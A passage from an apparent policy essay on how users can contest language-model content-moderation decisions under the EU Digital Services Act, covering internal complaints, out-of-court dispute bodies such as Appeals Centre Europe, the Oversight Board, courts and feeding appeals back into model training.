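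The timing of AI advice also seems to matter. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested several ways of making people think before they relied on AI advice about food. In one, people made their own choice before seeing the system's suggestion. As a group, these methods reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did, though people liked the most effective ones least.

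All three experiments are indirect evidence, because none involved moderators or complaints. A complaint helps the reviewer in a way a scan doesn't, because the user has already said that the verdict is wrong and, if the form allows it, why. Without the user's explanation, a reviewer may see only the model's argument, so the new text field could improve human review at Meta even if it changes nothing else.

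The DSA doesn't specify how much a person must do for a decision to stop being "solely" automated. European data protection law uses similar wording, and its regulators have said that the person's involvement must be more than a token gesture and that the person must have the authority and competence to change the outcome. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that a computed credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. A judge who applied the same reasoning to Article 20 might ask how often reviewers disagree with the model. Judges might not apply it, however, since the two laws have different purposes.

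Reviewers are a real check if they form a first view before seeing the model's verdict, have time to read the complaint and the surrounding conversation, and can restore the post without anyone's approval. A platform can test whether the verdict influences them. Suppose it splits 2,000 complaints at random, and reviewers who see the verdict restore 120 of their 1,000 posts, while those who don't see it restore 200 of theirs. Seeing the verdict then led reviewers to restore about 80 fewer people's posts. Experts would still have to read some of these posts, because the model may have been right.

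### Taking the dispute outside

If Meta rejects the complaint, Article 21 lets the author choose any certified out-of-court dispute body that covers the subject. *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System* (Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei, 2026) counts eleven such bodies, all currently free for users. Platforms must engage with them in good faith but don't have to follow their decisions.

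Appeals Centre Europe, based in Dublin, covers Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and several other services. After checking that it can take a case, it asks the platform for the post. Its reviewers then decide, taking human rights into account, whether the removal followed the platform's own policies, including any exceptions.

The commenter has a good case under Meta's policy, which doesn't protect age by itself. Unless another rule prohibits the comment, the reviewers should find that it was allowed, and they can do so without knowing why the model removed it. On a platform whose rule forbids only "hateful" posts, the reviewers would have to decide whether the word covers generations, and their judgment would replace the model's.

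Other dispute bodies apply the law rather than a platform's terms. Impress Dispute Resolutions (2026), which opened on 8 September, handles disputes about illegal content. It can help someone whose post a platform removed as unlawful, but not someone whose lawful joke a model classified as hateful under the platform's terms.

Demand has grown quickly. Appeals Centre Europe received 43,000 disputes between October 2025 and September 2026, out of more than 65,000 since November 2024, according to its *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026). It overturned 74% of platforms' decisions where it could review the content. EconoTimes' *EU Appeals Center Finds Rule Breaches in 86% of 1,000+ Scam Cases* (2026) reports that the Centre initially considered more than 19,600 of the disputes eligible, and that its reviewers had content to examine in nearly 5,000 decisions.

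The 74% includes disputes about posts that platforms left up, including the scam cases, so it is not an error rate for removals. People also presumably dispute the decisions they have most reason to think wrong. The Centre's previous overall figure was 59%, and scams account for only part of the rise. Excluding the scam cases (about 1,000 of the 5,000, at 86%) lowers the figure only to roughly 71%.

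Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026), which covers April 2025 to March 2026, separates the kinds of dispute.

| Dispute | Decisions after reviewing the content | Overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Platform removed a post | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| of which, removed as hate speech | 77 | 45% |
| Platform left a post up | Over 2,100 | 63% |
| Platform suspended an account | Under 150 | 35% |

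The commenter belongs in the second row, where outside reviewers disagreed with the platform a little less than half the time. That rate is still high for decisions that users could already have contested inside the platform, though 77 cases is a small sample. The table doesn't separate decisions by models from decisions by people, but one of the Centre's newer case studies concerns satire that an automated system removed.

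The Centre began with a grant from the trust that administers Meta's Oversight Board, according to the Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *What We Can Learn from the First Digital Services Act Out-of-Court Dispute*. Despite this connection, its decisions show no obvious favour to Meta. It overturned 55% of Facebook's removals and 47% of Instagram's, compared with 49% of TikTok's.

### Winning without a review

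In the earlier report, the Centre made most of its decisions without judging the post. If a platform doesn't supply the content within 30 days, the Centre can issue a "default decision" in the user's favour, and it did so in 72% of more than 10,200 decisions. Reviews were rarest for account suspensions, where over 5,000 eligible requests led to fewer than 150 reviewed decisions because platforms did not hand over the last post that had counted against the account.

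Google supplied two of the more than 850 items that Appeals Centre Europe requested in the year to September 2026. *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes* recounts that YouTube responded to an earlier report by saying the Centre lacked the privacy safeguards needed to share user data. The two have since signed a data-sharing agreement. According to the Centre, YouTube also maintains that comments fall outside the DSA, so someone who wrote the same line about boomers under a YouTube video might have nowhere to appeal.

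A user who wins by default gets a letter saying so, but the post may still not be restored. Even after a full review, the Centre often doesn't know whether the platform complied. It sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions in disputes that three campaign groups had brought over posts left online, and knew of only a handful that platforms had carried out. Some users do succeed. In December 2025, a Czech photographer disputed the removal of a nude photograph with the nipples blurred out, and Meta restored it in March. But the Centre took 65 days on average to decide a case. It has since cut that by two weeks, which is still too slow for comments under a news story, because hardly anyone will be reading them by then.

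The European Commission's *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, published on 13 November 2026, identifies five problem areas: which decisions a body can review, how platforms and bodies exchange case information, how platforms tell users that the bodies exist, who pays, and whether platforms carry out the decisions. The study concludes that the system works and is developing, but that its effectiveness depends on clearer law, more consistent procedures and better cooperation. None of the five areas concerns how the platform reached its original decision, so fixing them all could still leave the model unexamined.

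Sullivan and colleagues think fees are the neglected problem. The idea for Article 21 drew on a laboratory game by Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec, in which outside dispute resolution made platforms' decisions more accurate. Complainants in the game paid a significant fee, which they got back if they won, and the result bound the platform. The DSA kept neither feature. It lets dispute settlement bodies charge users a nominal fee, but they compete for users and have stopped charging one, while platforms pay whether they win or lose. Sullivan and colleagues argue that this rewards bodies for handling more cases, not for handling them well.

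They work with a partnership that runs a working group of platforms, and platforms pay these bills, but they are right that the experiment tested a different system. A fee would also deter most of the people this section is about, since hardly anyone would risk ten euros on a Facebook comment. The Centre's reviewers sided with the user in most of the cases they could examine, which would be unlikely if most complaints were frivolous.

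### The Oversight Board and the courts

A user whose complaint Meta has rejected can appeal to the Oversight Board. The Board accepts only a tiny share of appeals and prefers those that raise wider questions, so an appeal about an ordinary comment has almost no chance of being heard. If the Board takes a case, its decision binds Meta on that post, and its charter commits Meta to consider whether it can apply the decision to identical posts in a similar context. The Board can also recommend changes to the rules, which Meta may decline.

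The Board has the best chance of any body outside Meta of learning about the model, because it has confidential access to the new enforcement system.

A user can sue at any stage, and a court, unlike any dispute body, can strike down the rule. In July 2021 Germany's Federal Court of Justice ordered Facebook to restore posts it had removed as hate speech. The judges held that the relevant terms were invalid because Facebook had not committed to telling users about a removal and reconsidering it after hearing their side. The ruling affected everyone in Germany who had agreed to those terms, not just those who sued.

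A court could treat a model's unwritten norm in much the same way. It wouldn't need to understand the model to find that no term of the contract applied. If the dispute depended on how the model works, the judge might want evidence from the developer, and national procedural rules would determine whether the developer had to provide it. Most people lack the money and time to go to court.

### Why the next post comes down too

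Restoring a post updates the platform's database but doesn't change the model. If another user later writes "Can't wait till the boomers are gone," the model will process it with the same parameters and prompt, and will probably remove it.

Suppose the model wrongly removes 1,000 comments about generations every month. If 2% of the authors complain and reviewers restore 80% of those comments, 16 come back and 984 stay down. A policy change that halved these errors would keep 500 more comments up each month, including comments whose authors would never have complained.

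To get that second result, the platform has to use the successful complaint to change the model's input or training. The simplest way is to edit the policy, for example by adding that generations are not a protected group. This works only to the extent that the model follows the new sentence, and staff need to check that the edit doesn't change other verdicts unintentionally. The platform can also add the restored comment to the prompt as an example, although GPT-5.6 flagged far too many Bluesky posts when given past decisions instead of detailed rules. Or the platform can retrain the model, if it has that option.

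Meta seems to do some retraining of this kind, since the training heise described included reviewers' past decisions in appeals. A successful appeal could then change later decisions, though the user would never find out.

This makes the quality of human review more important, because the next version of the model is trained to repeat the reviewers' mistakes. Suppose 1,000 people complain about wrongly removed jokes, and reviewers who have already seen the model's verdict uphold 700 of the removals. The next version then learns from 700 human-approved examples that such jokes break the rules. Wisniak fears a self-perpetuating loop when one automated system decides appeals against another. The same loop can form with human reviewers if they mostly agree with the verdicts they are shown.

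Outside bodies have even less influence on the model. Appeals Centre Europe decides individual disputes and doesn't comment on policy in its decisions, although it hopes that patterns in them will reveal systemic risks. Very large platforms have some reason to take such bodies' decisions seriously, because Article 35 of the DSA lists carrying them out among the ways to reduce those risks. But a platform could carry out the Centre's decisions by restoring each post it was told to, while its model kept making the same mistake.

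### Arguing with the model's reason

The statement of reasons is often all a user has to argue against, so it matters whether the model's explanation gives them something to contest. Suppose Meta tells a user, "Your comment attacks people because of their age, which our rules protect." The user can quote the rule, point out that it protects age only alongside another characteristic, and ask for the comment back. The user can make this argument even if the explanation doesn't describe what happened inside the model, because Meta sent it as its own reason and it misstates the rule.

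The author's position is weaker if they hope to overturn the decision by disproving the reason given for it. Wisniak warns that a model's explanation may misrepresent both its decision and the policy, and in the tests on reclaimed slurs, new definitions changed the models' justifications more than their decisions. A platform could therefore concede the point about age, have the model produce another reason, perhaps that the comment wished for people's deaths, and leave the comment down. Article 20 requires the platform to give reasons for rejecting a complaint but doesn't expressly stop it from giving new ones. The fair course would be to let the author answer the new reason before the decision becomes final.

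A reviewer can sometimes check whether a model's stated reason affected its decision. If the stated reason for removing the comment is that "gone" implied death, staff can delete the sentence containing that word and submit the rest, "Boomers wrecked this town." If the model still flags it, the supposed death wish was at most part of the cause. The user can't run this test because only the platform has the prompt, but a dispute body could ask for the result.

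Users can base an appeal on a model's stated reason when it misquotes a rule or misstates a fact, because a person can check the rule against the policy and the fact against the post. But the stated reason is poor evidence of what the platform needs to fix.

### Faster explanations and appeals

Supporters expect language models to make this process better, and it has plenty of room for improvement. Wisniak, who is mostly critical, also sees several possible benefits. A model could tell the maker of an hour-long video which moments broke the rules, so that the maker can cut only those. It could explain a removal immediately, accept the appeal in the same conversation, and pass complicated cases to a person. Users who don't know the platform's vocabulary could describe the problem in their own words instead of choosing from a menu.

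Speed matters in appeals because a correct decision after two months is of little use to someone who commented on this morning's news. Platforms can also provide clear explanations at little cost by having a model write them. But if an explanation is false, users may waste their only appeal refuting a reason that had no effect on the decision.

Wisniak would let models sort appeals but not decide them. A platform could go slightly further and let a second model restore posts quickly, while requiring a person to make any decision to reject an appeal. Read literally, Article 20 rules this out, since it covers all decisions on complaints, but few users would object to an automated decision in their favour. People who had reported a threat might object if a machine put it back up, and spammers would appeal everything. The platform could limit automated restorations to categories where a mistake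 does little damage, such as rudeness. It would also need a second model that doesn't make the same mistakes as the first, or the appeal will just repeat the original decision.
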